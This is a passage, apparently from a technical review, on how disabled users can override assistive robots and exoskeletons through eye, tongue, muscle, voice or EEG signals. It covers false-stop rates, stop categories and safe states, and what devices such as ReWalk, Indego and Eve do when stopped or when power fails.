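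Users have much more time to correct a mistake they can undo, because the harm is not final when the movement ends. Users of Nanavati and colleagues' robot can pause it at any time, send it back a step or steer it themselves. The home user sometimes let the robot position the fork above the food, paused it, and did the rest manually.

Designers can make a device's actions easier to reverse by having it commit to fewer movements at a time. Some learned controllers plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it, then look again. *Learning to Assist* (2026) tested this with a robot that had to work out when its human partner wanted help. Carrying out 12 steps of a 16-step plan before looking again could cause false starts, and carrying out fewer steps reduced them. But longer commitments can make movement smoother and easier to predict, so a robot that reconsiders constantly may be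 harder to supervise.

*WAFFLE* shows how a designer might deliberately give up reversibility. Participants tended to open their mouths as the food arrived, which falsely triggered a stop. For the tests with the two impaired users, the researchers therefore made the robot complete its approach once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. This prevented the false stops, but it also made the robot ignore the user's cues where a mistake would hurt. A robot that does this needs another stop that still works within that distance.

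Reversing a device's motion isn't always safe. A robot that retraces its path might pull a fork out from between someone's teeth or drag a snagged sleeve the wrong way. Nobody can undo a defibrillator's shock or a fall. When a task becomes irreversible partway through, the best time to ask for approval is just before that point. For a feeding arm, that is just before the last few centimetres.

### Is control in advance still an override?

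A person who chooses limits, switches on a reflex or picks an assertiveness level is controlling the device before it acts. One argument for calling this an override is that the user's decision determines what the device does, and the user can make it without panic or time pressure. With the balance-assisting boots, it is the only decision the user can make in time.

Control in advance also frees the user's attention. Nanavati's co-author had hoped to work while he ate but gave up because he had to watch the robot. By contrast, both people who tried *WAFFLE* at home gave it the highest possible score for feeling in control when they ate alone, though they gave the robot no commands. One told Padmanabha and colleagues, "I'm in control of the meal."

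The argument against is stronger. A setting made last week isn't a response to what the device is doing now, and it can't account for the user since finding the soup too hot or changing their mind. Overrides exist largely for such cases. Feeling in control doesn't settle the question, because a user can feel in control of a device that hasn't made a serious mistake yet.

Choosing a device's settings in advance is valuable, but it isn't an override, and a manufacturer shouldn't be able to list a settings menu as one. But the same settings can work as an override during use. If a user turns down the force limit while an exoskeleton is squeezing her arm, and it loosens its grip in time, she has overridden it.

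### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method should depend on how long the user needs to respond and how bad the harm could be. Designers should measure how long each user takes to respond with their own input device while doing something else, and check that even the slow responses fit within the time available.

| | Minor or reversible harm | Serious, irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The user has enough time | Let the device act, with a stop and a way to go back | Ask for approval before the irreversible part |
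| The user lacks time, but the device can slow down or wait | Slow it down, or announce the action and allow a long enough veto | Slow it down near the body and ask for approval |
| The user lacks time and the device has to act at once | Use a reflex that the user can switch off and take over from | Use a reflex only if tests show that it prevents more serious harm than it causes, with strict limits and a separate monitor |

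Harm that the user can't notice belongs in the bottom row, even if it develops slowly. A patient who never realises that a stimulator is changing her mood has no time to respond, so she needs a limit on the device's output and someone or something else to check it.

The feeding arm belongs in the middle row. A six-second countdown may be enough for the woman with the scanning menu when the arm is carrying yoghurt on a soft spoon, but when it is carrying a fork, it should stop short of her face and wait for her to confirm.

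## Overriding a device without hands or voice

Someone who can't move below the neck may be able to drink with the help of an arm exoskeleton, but she can't use her hands to stop it. If she has also lost her voice, she has to override it with her eyes, tongue, breath, one remaining muscle or brain activity. Software usually has to interpret these signals, so the override passes through a classifier, just as the original command did. The classifier can miss a stop she wants or detect one she doesn't, so the people who depend most on a device may have the least reliable way to override it.

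### A glance that reopens the hand

Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, tested an override that needs only the eyes. Twelve healthy volunteers wore a motorised exoskeleton on the right hand and imagined grasping something. Imagining a hand movement weakens an EEG rhythm over the part of the brain that controls movement, and the exoskeleton closed for as long as the software detected this weakening. To override it, the volunteers looked all the way to the left or right without turning their heads. Electrodes on the skin beside the eyes detected the eye movement (electrooculography, or EOG), and the exoskeleton fully reopened in one second.

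The volunteers did the test once with EEG alone and once with the glance available as well. Each time, a screen showed 24 green squares, meaning "close the hand", and 24 red squares, meaning "don't move", for five seconds each. The researchers counted a safety violation whenever the hand closed by more than 25% during a red square. They assumed that most everyday objects are smaller than 75% of the hand's span, so a hand closed by 25% or less would not yet be pressing on them.

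| | EEG alone | EEG and glance |
|---|---|---|
| Average closing when the hand should close | 64% | 61% |
| Average closing when it should stay open | 36% | 12% |
| Red squares with a safety violation | 46% | 10% |
| Furthest unwanted closing | 62% | 28% |

The glance removed most of the unwanted movement, and the small drop in wanted closing was not statistically significant. But the volunteers were told to look at their hand throughout. At a dinner table, people look sideways at the salt or at whoever is talking, and a big enough glance could open a hand that is holding a glass. The override was also a lot of work. Volunteers used it in 61% of trials on average, so it was more like a second set of controls than an emergency stop.

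The override worked largely because the exoskeleton was slow. Closing fully took up to five seconds, which left more than a second before the hand reached the 25% limit. That speed is fine for picking up a cup but too slow for catching one. A hand that closed in one second would pass the limit in a quarter of a second, about the quickest average response time to a robot arm in Helander and colleagues' pilot experiment. The volunteers also knew from the red square that any movement was wrong, so they had almost nothing to decide.

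### From volunteers to paralysed users

In 2016, Soekadar and colleagues used a wheelchair-mounted version of this system outside the laboratory. It enabled quadriplegic people with completely paralysed fingers to eat and drink by themselves, according to *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous...* (Crea, Nann and colleagues, 2018). They could start a grasp whenever they liked. Sideways eye movements opened the hand and also interrupted unintended grasps. Using the same gesture for both lets users practise the override every time they put something down.

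Crea and colleagues extended the method to the whole arm. Seven healthy men used an exoskeleton to reach for a cup, grasp it, drink, put it back and let go. They started each arm movement by glancing right and closed and opened the hand by imagining hand movements, while a camera guided the arm's path. They could reset the whole system at any time by glancing left.

The eye signals were much faster and more accurate than the brain signals (EEG). The men took 1.49 s on average to start an action with their eyes and 2.75 s with imagined movement. The software recognised 94.3% of intended eye signals and raised false alarms 5.7% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 17.0% for EEG.

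Those figures describe how well people could start actions, but the study did not test how well the leftward glance worked as a veto. If a veto also took 1.49 s, an arm moving at 25 cm/s would travel 37 cm before the signal arrived. Crea and colleagues write that every brain-controlled device will need a veto, which agrees with the ethical demand for one. They add that later studies should compare different vetoes in everyday life. *User Based Development and Test of the EXOTIC Exoskeleton* (Thøgersen, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later trial by Nann and colleagues included five people with chronic stroke.

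*An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a newer system in which users instruct a robot arm through EEG. If the software is misreading them, they can look away to cancel the command before the arm carries it out. The software's accuracy was 70% on recorded data and 86% in live use. The paper attributes the improvement to this cancelling and to a method that smooths out single wrong readings, so it's unclear how much the gaze contributed. Even so, this is a sensible stage for a veto, because someone who looks away by accident only has to give the instruction again.

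### Error-related potentials

Unlike these methods, an error-related potential requires no action from the user, because it is a change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs when a person sees a mistake. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes its usual form. When people make their own mistake in a choice task, electrodes towards the front of the scalp record a dip about 80 milliseconds (ms) later, then a larger rise between 200 and 500 ms after the mistake. The response also occurs when a machine makes the mistake.

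Researchers first used these signals where mistakes do little harm. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) describes an experiment with eleven people that used them to cancel letters a brain-controlled typing system had got wrong. The detector was 89% accurate, and typing speed rose by 49%. A typing system picks one letter at a time, so the software can check for the response at known times, but a robot arm can go wrong at any moment, which requires constant checking.

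Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) addressed this harder problem in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*. Fifteen people steered a robot arm towards a target by moving one hand on a table. In 30% of trials, the arm suddenly stopped responding and rose by 5 cm. If the software then detected an error potential, the arm came back down and the person regained control. The software succeeded in 70% of these trials. It also falsely detected an error in 13.2% of the trials without a fault. Those trials lasted about two seconds each, so there would be about four false detections a minute if the arm were in constant motion. The researchers recorded the false detections but did not let them affect the arm, so the participants never experienced them.

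Error potentials also take time to recognise. Lopes-Dias and colleagues' classifier needed about three quarters of a second because it examined the EEG from 300 to 750 ms after the error. In *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, the useful stretch of signal ended about 835 ms after the error on average. The surprised participants in Sugimoto's experiment let go of a button in 530 ms on average. A button is therefore probably faster for anyone who can work one, but an error potential could save a lot of time for someone whose alternative is a scanning menu that takes 2.5 s.

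Some press coverage gives the opposite impression. De Boer's *Robots Read Brain Signals and Stop Mistakes in Real Time* says that engineers at Oklahoma State University can detect error signals 300 ms before a person physically reacts. The university's announcement of the project, *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026), does not include that figure, name a paper or report an accuracy. In it, Hemanth Manjunatha, who leads the work, says only that the brain reacts to an error faster than a hand can move to fix it. That may be true of the brain's first response, but software still has to record enough of the signal to recognise it. The 300 ms figure may misreport the delay between an error and the rise in the EEG that follows it.

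The project's design is more promising than the headline. When the robot detects an error potential, it can slow down or return control to the operator instead of stopping. A false detection does much less harm if it only slows the robot than if it stops it. The robot must also obey fixed safety rules.

Error potentials might help a user who isn't watching the device. *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* (Kim and Kirchner, 2023) describes an experiment in which eight students wore a motorised arm support that sometimes moved the wrong way for a quarter of a second. Software could recognise the brain's response even though the students felt the error instead of seeing it. The students also pressed a button at each error, which might have made the response easier to detect, but preliminary tests suggested that detection didn't require the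 button press.

An exoskeleton that misreads its user's brain activity can also produce the signal. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Kumar, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), nine healthy people controlled an arm exoskeleton by imagining that they were reaching. When it stopped or moved against their intention, their EEG rose at about 0.4 s and dipped at about 0.6 s. A classifier tested on people whose data it had not been trained on could distinguish errors from correct actions with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers analyzed recordings, and they discarded 36% of the data because of eye movements and other interference, during which an override would still have to work.

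Kumar and colleagues found no clear error potential when participants could watch a bar on a screen and see a failure coming. The signal seems to depend on surprise, so a user who has learned to expect a certain mistake might produce a weaker signal even when they want to stop it just as much. Achanccaray and colleagues cite studies in which boredom and a heavy mental workload also weakened the signal. Detection accuracy in the 13 papers they reviewed ranged from 54% to 87.2%, and all of the work took place in laboratories. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, accuracy with a real robot averaged 90% but ranged from 73% to 98% across participants.

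A more basic objection to calling this an override is that an override is a deliberate act, and nobody decides to have an error potential. A slamming door may startle a user, and so may a movement that turns out to be exactly what she wanted. Stopping a device at every sign of surprise can be a good protective function, but she also needs a way to disagree with it.

In a system built by DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, a robot paused when its supervisor's EEG suggested that it had chosen the wrong place to drill. The supervisor then corrected it with a hand gesture, which the software read from muscle signals. Achanccaray and colleagues report that the system reached the correct target 97.3% of the time, even though it detected error potentials with only about 54% accuracy in tests with two people. For someone who cannot move their hands, a glance could replace the gesture.

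### Tongue, muscle, breath and voice

Thøgersen and colleagues reviewed the usual controls for people with complete tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), including chin sticks, sip-and-puff straws, voice, eye tracking and brain signals. They found that each was conspicuous, slow or limited to a few commands, or needed a lot of calibration. Users controlled the team's own arm exoskeleton with the tongue and could start a command in 0.76 s. Ten able-bodied people and three with tetraplegia tested it on tasks such as drinking and picking up snacks.

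This exoskeleton moves only while the user is commanding it, which is its best feature for override. She stops it by releasing the tongue sensor, so no classifier has to recognise a special stop signal. If the sensor loses its connection, a controller built this way can treat the missing signal as a stop. However, she has to keep up the command for the whole movement, which removes some of the convenience of autonomy. The arm could also keep moving if her tongue is pressing on the sensor during a spasm.

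A time limit can contain the effect of a stuck command. *Tongue-Controlled Hand Exoskeleton Achieves 96% Grasping Success* (Nandi, 2026) describes a hand exoskeleton that five people with tetraplegia tested. Each wore a dental retainer with 15 sensors and used the tongue to move a small titanium ball across them. One version opened the fingers by stimulating forearm muscles for at most two seconds at a time. The researchers chose this limit to prevent muscle fatigue, but it would also limit the effect of a stuck command.

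Muscle signals suit people who can still move even slightly. *A dexterous soft hand exoskeleton restores intentional grasping* (Nassour, Berberich and colleagues, 2026) describes a glove designed with a man whose right hand was almost completely paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. He could still tense one muscle that bends the thumb, and he preferred using it to pressing buttons. In a game that tested his control, the software detected 97.1% of his attempts to start a grasp but only 82.4% of his attempts to stop one.

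When the man tried to grasp, he said, the glove "should understand that and help and not do nothing," so he preferred a sensitive setting. That setting also mistook 5.4% of resting periods for attempts to grasp. The researchers therefore added a second classifier, which uses a longer stretch of the signal and can cancel a false grasp within 500 ms. On test data, it cut false grasps to 0.4% without cancelling any real ones. This approach suits a soft glove, which can do little harm in half a second. The correction is automatic, though, and the man still had only an 82.4% chance of stopping a grasp himself.

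A user can signal a stop by breath or voice. A puff into a straw works only if the straw is in the user's mouth, and during a meal the spoon may be there instead. The word "stop" halted the arm every time in *VoiceGuard*'s laboratory tests, but someone with a full mouth can't say it clearly. The table compares the signals, but its figures come from different tasks and can't be used to rank them.

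| Signal | How the user stops the device | What tests have found | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Looks far to one side | 94.3% of signals recognised, 1.49 s to start an action (Crea and colleagues) | Looking around, eyes shut |
| Tongue | Releases the command | 0.76 s to start a command (Thøgersen and colleagues) | Spasm, food in the mouth |
| Muscle | Tenses it again | 82.4% of stops detected in one man (Nassour and colleagues) | Weakness, fatigue, spasm |
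| Breath | Puffs into a straw | No comparable figure | Straw out of reach, coughing |
| Voice | Says "stop" | Worked every time for laboratory members | Full mouth, coughing, loss of speech |
| Error potential | Does nothing deliberate | 70% of errors detected (Lopes-Dias and colleagues) | Boredom, distraction, expected errors |

### Missed stops and false stops

An override detector's hit rate is the proportion of intended overrides that it detects. Its false-alarm rate is the proportion of occasions without an intended override on which it goes off.

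Whether those rates are good enough depends on how often the device is wrong. If a proportion p of its actions are wrong, and the override has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, then:

false stops per true stop = f(1 − p) / (h × p)

Crea and colleagues reported 94.3% hits and 5.7% false alarms for eye signals. They did not measure a veto, but if a veto had the same rates and one action in 100 were wrong, there would be about six false stops for every true one (0.057 × 0.99 / (0.943 × 0.01)). An arm that makes 300 movements a day would stop correctly about three times and needlessly about 17 times, because most of its movements are right.

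Improving the device makes this ratio worse. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, there are about 60 false stops for each true one.

Laboratory tests understate the problem of false detections because they include so many faults. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the researchers made the robot fail in 20% to 35% of trials. In Lopes-Dias and colleagues' experiment, 30% of trials had a fault, and the detector's rates imply more than two true detections for each false one. If only one trial in 100 had a fault, the same rates would produce about 19 false detections for each true one.

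Accuracy can be just as misleading because it counts all correct answers together. If one action in 100 is wrong, a detector that never goes off is 99% accurate. A detector in *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface(BCI) Based on Error-Related Potentials* had an average accuracy of 96.7% but caught only 69.3% of errors.

An engineer can lower the false-alarm rate by demanding a stronger signal, at the cost of missing more real overrides. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well a detector separates the two cases, apart from where the engineer has set the threshold:

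d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 94.3% becomes 1.58 and a false-alarm rate of 5.7% becomes −1.58, so d′ is 3.16. Crea and colleagues give 3.63 because they averaged the participants' individual values. A detector that only guesses has a d′ of 0. In Witkowski and colleagues' hand exoskeleton test, adding the glance raised the average d′ from 0.89 to 1.55.

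The next table varies the threshold while keeping d′ at 3.16. It assumes 10,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, and normally distributed signals. Real signals may not be normally distributed, especially at the extremes, so the last row is a rough estimate.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94.3% | 94 | 564 |
| 1% | 80% | 80 | 99 |
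| 0.1% | 53% | 53 | 10 |

The best row depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For a spoon of yoghurt, missing half of the faulty movements might be better than hundreds of interruptions. For a fork near the eyes, the first row could be worth the interruptions. A single threshold can't suit both, so it would make sense for the device to become more sensitive to an override as the danger rises.

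A detector that runs continuously can also raise false alarms between actions. *Induction of Neural Plasticity Using a Low-Cost Open Source Brain-Computer Interface* cites always-on EEG systems that detected 67% to 85% of intended movements, with 0.5 to 2.8 false detections a minute, or 10 to 56 over a 20-minute meal. Those systems detected commands to move, but an EEG stop command would have the same difficulty. The paper suggests accepting signals only during set periods. For an override, the natural choice is whenever the device is moving.

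Frequent false stops would give users a good reason to turn an override off. If 17 of the 20 stops in a day are needless, and each one means starting the movement again or calling a carer, the override is one of the most annoying parts of the device. Turning it off also removes the three useful stops. None of these experiments measured how many false stops people will tolerate, which is a serious gap. The little evidence on users' feelings concerns unintended movements instead. Four of Witkowski's 12 volunteers said that the unintended movements when the glance was unavailable left them somewhat dissatisfied and frustrated over time. Nassour's participant, however, accepted some false movements in return for a glove that responded when he wanted it to. He might have had little patience with an override that repeatedly made the glove release his fork.

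A more deliberate signal would reduce accidental stops. Witkowski and colleagues suggest a glance to the left followed by one to the right to put their system to sleep. People rarely make this sequence by chance, but it takes longer than a single glance. A device could pause briefly after one glance and cancel the action after the full sequence. A false alarm would then usually cause only a short wait.

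### Why an override needs its own sensors

If the same sensor carries the command and the override, one fault can cause a wrong movement and also prevent the user from stopping it. Suppose again that 100 actions in 10,000 are wrong and that the override misses 5.7% of them. If the two failures are independent, about six wrong actions go unstopped. But if a loose electrode both causes the wrong actions and blocks the override, all 100 could go unstopped.

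Some recent designs still use the same signal to start and stop the device. *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Mitra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which EEG both starts and stops the exoskeleton's help. This is convenient because the user needs only one cap and thinks about the movement itself. It seems reasonable as the normal way to end an exercise, but it should not be the only way to stop.

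Stopping through the command channel can also be harder than starting. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes a walking exoskeleton by Ferrero and colleagues in which EEG classification was 64.1% accurate when the user was still and 60.1% when moving. Starting was relatively reliable, but the rate of successful stops stayed below 65%. The user has to give the stop command while moving, when classification is less accurate. Nassour's participant, using his one muscle, had a similar gap between starting and stopping.

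Even signals from different parts of the body can interfere with each other. Eye movements show up strongly in EEG, so Lopes-Dias and colleagues asked participants to keep their eyes on the target. A user who glances sideways in response to an error could spoil the recording of the error potential. If a device uses both signals, the glance should take priority because it is deliberate and easier to detect.

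An override with its own sensor can still fail along with the normal controls if the same system processes both signals. In Witkowski's experiment, the same software handled the brain and eye signals, so a crash could have disabled both the command and the override. A safer design would send the eye signal through a small separate circuit that can halt the motors by itself.

The body can also be a shared point of failure, since a cough can disrupt the voice, breath and eyes at once. For the woman with the feeding arm, a sensor on a muscle that coughing doesn't disturb would be a better backup than a second signal from her face. If she has no such muscle, an arm that moves only while she holds a command has an advantage, because a cough is likely to interrupt the command and stop the spoon.

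Designers can test whether an override is independent of the command sensor by disconnecting the sensor while the device is moving and checking that the user can still stop it. They should repeat the test when the user is tired, talking or eating. They will also need to repeat it as a disease like ALS progresses, because within a year the user may lose control of the muscle that operates the override.

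## What the device should do once it is overridden

Designers have to decide beforehand what a device should do after a stop command. Switching off the motors is often the wrong response. An exoskeleton that loses power may drop its wearer, and a robotic arm that freezes may keep pressing on a trapped hand. Engineers therefore choose a safe state for each device, meaning the condition that should do the least harm when someone stops the device or it breaks. One device may need several safe states, because a state that is safe at one moment can be dangerous a second later.

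### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine-safety engineers divide stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine, but leaves the power on so the motors can hold it still. Engineers devised these categories for industrial machines, which people rarely wear or ride in. The table shows what each stop would probably do to four assistive devices.

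| | Category 0: cut power at once | Category 1: brake, then cut power | Category 2: stop and hold under power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair on a slope | Parking brakes grip suddenly and may throw the user forward | Slows smoothly, then the parking brakes hold it | Motors hold it until the battery runs out |
| Standing exoskeleton | Wearer falls unless the joints lock or resist | The same, unless it sits the wearer down first | Wearer stays standing, with crutches for balance |
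| Prosthetic knee in mid-step | May buckle under the user's weight | May buckle a moment later | Supports the user if the foot is down, but may trip them if it is in the air |
| Arm holding a hot drink | Jerks to a halt if it has brakes, and drops if it doesn't | Slows smoothly, but the gripper may open when the power goes | Keeps the cup where it is |

Most powered wheelchairs have parking brakes that engage when the current stops. Without them, a wheelchair on a 5-degree slope would reach walking pace in under two seconds, ignoring friction. But stopping from 1.5 m/s in 0.2 s means a deceleration of about three quarters of gravity, which could throw someone with weak trunk muscles out of the seat. Stopping over a full second is much gentler but takes 75 cm instead of 15 cm. A category 1 stop, in which the motors slow the wheelchair before their power is cut, is therefore suitable unless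 something is right in front of it.

No single stop category suits a prosthetic knee for a whole step. Holding the knee under power is safest while it carries the user's weight, but holding it bent while the foot is in the air could leave the user without a leg to land on. If the stop command comes mid-swing, the leg should probably finish straightening, reach the ground and then hold.

When a self-balancing exoskeleton receives a stop command, it should stop walking but keep balancing. It stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it could topple if it held them rigid.

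Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes a similar point about industrial robots, since stopping one partway through a task can create new risks. The article recommends choosing random points in a task at which to withdraw the robot's permission to act, then comparing what it does with an exit plan approved in advance. Designers of a prosthetic leg could run a similar test by triggering a stop at many points in the stride while the user walks in a harness.

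### What exoskeletons do when the power fails

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation lists a fail-safe mode for lost balance or malfunction as a common feature of exoskeletons. But the summaries that accompany the FDA's decisions on individual devices, most of them written by the manufacturers, describe very different modes.

According to a 2014 summary hosted by the medical-device consultancy Innolitics, the ReWalk lowers its wearer into a sitting position when the power fails. The wearer's weight turns the motors, and the magnetic field inside them resists, so the joints fold slowly. The summary calls this a "graceful collapse". According to Innolitics, a 2020 version of the device kept this feature.

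The Indego and EksoNR exoskeletons keep their wearers standing when the power fails. The knees lock and the hips move freely, as in an unpowered leg brace, according to FDA summaries (FDA, 2017; FDA, 2025).

| Exoskeleton | If the power fails | If the wearer loses balance | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWalk | Sinks slowly into a sitting position | Sits back down if this happens while standing up | Crutches and a trained companion |
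| Indego | Knees lock, hips move freely | Adjusts during the fall to reduce the risk of injury | Crutches, cane or walker, and a trained companion or therapist |
| EksoNR | Knees lock, hips move freely | No fall detection | Crutches, cane or walker, and a therapist |
| Atalante X | Relies on an external safety system | Relies on an external safety system | Safety system and a trained operator |

Sinking is safer if there is a chair behind the wearer. If there isn't, the wearer ends up on the floor and will probably need help getting up, though the slow descent should make injury less likely. Locked knees keep the wearer off the floor, but only if the wearer can stay balanced. If the hips are free, the upper body can still fold forwards, so the wearer has to hold it up with crutches. EksoNR wearers with a spinal cord injury need fairly good strength in both arms. Another exoskeleton, described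 by Innolitics, locks the pelvis as well as the knees, which would support the upper body but make it harder for the wearer to shift it to regain balance.

The Atalante X exoskeleton balances by itself and needs no crutches. In 2025 the FDA extended its clearance to people with injuries as high as the C4 level of the neck, many of whom could not hold crutches. Locking the knees would not keep these users upright, so the device must be used with a safety system. FDA's *510(k) Summary Atalante X* specified a safety rail for the previous version. This is reasonable in a rehabilitation centre, where a trained operator is always present.

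An override differs from a power failure because the device still has power when its user tells it to stop. Matching the response to the problem is much better than having one emergency mode for everything, and the ReWalk does this. When its wearer stops walking, it stays standing. If a leg hits an obstacle and the torque passes a limit, the device alerts the wearer with a buzzer and vibration and moves the leg back to a standing position. If the main computer fails, the wearer or a helper can fold the legs into a sitting position with manual buttons.

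The ReWalk's safe states have not always worked in testing, however. Two devices each completed 73,000 cycles of sitting and standing without structural failure, but they sometimes became "stuck" in an inoperable state. The FDA considered this acceptable because the instructions explain how to recover, although a wearer whose device stuck halfway up would have to follow them from a half-squat.

### A self-balancing exoskeleton at home

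Wandercraft, the French maker of the Atalante X, now makes Eve, a self-balancing exoskeleton for home use. The FDA cleared it on 3 August 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Users steer it by remote control. They can have a spinal cord injury at any level, provided they can operate the remote and tolerate standing.

A kitchen has no safety rail, so Eve relies on another person. According to Wandercraft, a trained companion must be present whenever Eve is used and stay within arm's reach while the user walks. Companions must pass a physical test showing that they can keep hold of Eve if the user loses balance. They also help the user out of the device if something goes wrong. *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet* (Kardoudi, 2026) misleadingly says that Eve lets people stand up or stir a pot "without anyone's help".

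A companion standing within reach but looking at a phone might well be too late to stop a fall. Suppose Eve's joints stayed rigid and it began to topple from 3 degrees off vertical. By a rough calculation that treats the user as a weight on top of a one-metre pole, the tilt would reach 15 degrees in about 0.7 s. That is not much longer than the 0.53 s that surprised people took on average to let go of a button in Sugimoto's experiment. Holding a 100 kg user, the heaviest Eve allows, at 15 degrees would take about 250 newtons, roughly the weight of 26 kg. Eve's own weight would add to this, and stopping the fall would take more force than holding the user still.

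Wandercraft limits Eve to firm, dry, level surfaces indoors and in adjoining spaces such as patios. Users may not take it on slopes or ramps. They also may not cross a public street in it, because it walks too slowly. These limits also make overriding the device safer, since a user can stop and wait on a patio but not in traffic.

There is little published evidence on how well the companion arrangement works. Wandercraft (2026) reports that a three-site trial met its main targets for walking, usability and daily activities, and that users and companions could learn to operate Eve. Kessler Foundation (2026), which ran one of the sites, reports the same. Wandercraft's own walking centre was another site. Neither announcement gives any figures, including how often a companion had to catch someone, which would be the most useful number. The FDA's database entry lists three registered trials but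 does not describe their results or what Eve does when its power fails.

Wandercraft (2025) announced that participants had a median success rate of 100% on critical mobility tasks after five training sessions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a median of 100% means that at least half of the participants succeeded every time, but nearly half could have failed at something. The study was also small, with a maximum of 14 participants, including companions, according to Veeva's trial listing, *Human Factors Validation Testing of the Wandercraft Personal Exoskeleton*.

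Wandercraft is also taking over Ekso Bionics, which makes the EksoNR (Boero, 2026, *La pépite française des exosquelettes, Wandercraft, s'offre un pionnier américain*). One company will then be responsible both for an exoskeleton that locks its own knees and for one that depends on a companion's grip.

### When stopping traps a hand

A robotic arm mounted on a wheelchair has no wearer to drop, so freezing seems a safer choice for it, but it may freeze while pressing on someone. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, explains that the first instant of a collision is too fast for a robot's controller to do much about. The controller can affect the next phase, when the robot keeps pushing or crushing, and most real injuries happen then.

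Researchers tested ten ways for a robot arm to react to a collision, using a device that imitates a human hand and measures the force on it. The arm struck the device at about 23 cm/s. The device's spring pushed back with 75 newtons for each millimetre of compression. If the arm froze with the spring compressed by 2 mm, it would keep pressing with 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kg, until somebody moved it.

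The arm can instead float, with the motors supporting its weight but no longer holding its position, so a trapped person can push it away. It can also retreat from the contact, although it may then hit something behind it. In the tests, a version that backed off by up to 9 cm caused a second collision, but the force of that collision stayed within the limits. Other versions retreated slightly too fast, and an arm that moved away in proportion to the force on it went far over the speed limit.

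These tests do not show that stopping is always a bad choice, since freezing and floating did best overall. If the person can step back, an arm that stays still is predictable and cannot hit anyone else. Floating or retreating is better when something behind the person, such as a table, keeps them from moving away. Vorndamme and colleagues assume that the robot has information about whether the person can move away, but a robot in someone's home may not.

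They also tested a compromise in which the arm floats until it has moved 2 cm and then stops. This leaves room to pull a hand out while making a second collision unlikely, and it seems a good default for an arm used at home. For a user who may be unable to push the arm or pull her hand out, the arm should slowly back off by a centimetre or two on its own.

The arm needs power to float, because its motors have to carry its weight. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the arm either drops or its brakes lock it in place, possibly on top of someone's hand. An emergency button that cuts all power could therefore make a trapped hand harder to free. An arm with such a button should also have a way to release the brakes manually while someone supports its weight.

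If the arm is holding a cup, letting the arm float could tip the cup. Vorndamme and colleagues tested a version that let the arm move freely in any direction but kept the gripper at the same angle. It kept a container nearly upright, whereas a freely floating arm tilted too far. But they tested it with a container of screws and did not limit how abruptly the container could move, so hot tea could still spill from a level cup.

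### Sudden changes of force

Handing control back to the device can be as risky as taking it away. Many controllers pull a device towards its planned position like a spring, with a force equal to the stiffness times the distance. Suppose a woman pushes her robotic feeding arm 10 cm aside during an override. If the controller has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and resumes with its old target, the arm will pull back with 50 newtons, which is more than the 35 newtons at which the dressing robot paused.

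The device should set the arm's current position as its new target before the controller resumes. The force then starts at zero, and the arm can move slowly from there.

In Vorndamme and colleagues' design, the robot returns to the point of the collision and then continues its task. They reason that this route is probably clear because the robot has just travelled along it. That reasoning holds for tables and walls, but a feeding arm's user may have moved her head into the arm's path, so the arm should check again where her face is before it moves.

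An override can also remove the device's force too suddenly. If an exoskeleton is holding up a man's arm and its motors shut off at once, his arm falls. Fading the support out over a second or two would prevent this, but it would delay his release if the exoskeleton were twisting his elbow. A better design would end the movement immediately and keep supporting the arm's weight until the arm is resting on something.

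### Knowing which mode is active

After an override, the user needs to know whether the device is off, waiting or about to move. The Indego signals this with vibration and with lights on the hip unit, where the wearer can see them. The EksoNR uses sounds and a display on a handheld controller, but the therapist holds the controller, so the wearer may have to rely on the sounds alone.

Confusion is more likely if an ordinary movement can act as a command. In walk mode, the ReWalk takes a step when its wearer leans forward. People also lean forward when they are tired or looking for a dropped key, so it helps that the device returns to stand mode when they stop walking. It also blocks some dangerous changes of mode, such as switching directly between walking and sitting. After the wearer chooses to sit or stand, the device waits three seconds before moving, which gives them time to prepare.

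FDA's *ReWalk® P6.0 510(k) Summary* (2022) reports three adverse events on stairs among European users between 2015 and May 2022. It attributes them to selecting the wrong mode, not following the instructions and a short handle at the top step, and concludes that they were not related to the device. That conclusion is too lenient, because users select the mode with the device's own controls. The number of events is low, but it can't be turned into a rate, because the events came from company records covering all European users, while the count of 18,038 stairs climbed came from a survey of 47 people.

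The ReWalk 7, cleared in 2025, should make it easier to correct a wrong mode. According to Innolitics, its wrist control has icons for the new modes, and an optional control on the right crutch can also change modes. With the crutch control, a wearer who notices the wrong mode at the top of a staircase can correct it without letting go of either crutch.

### Who may restart the device

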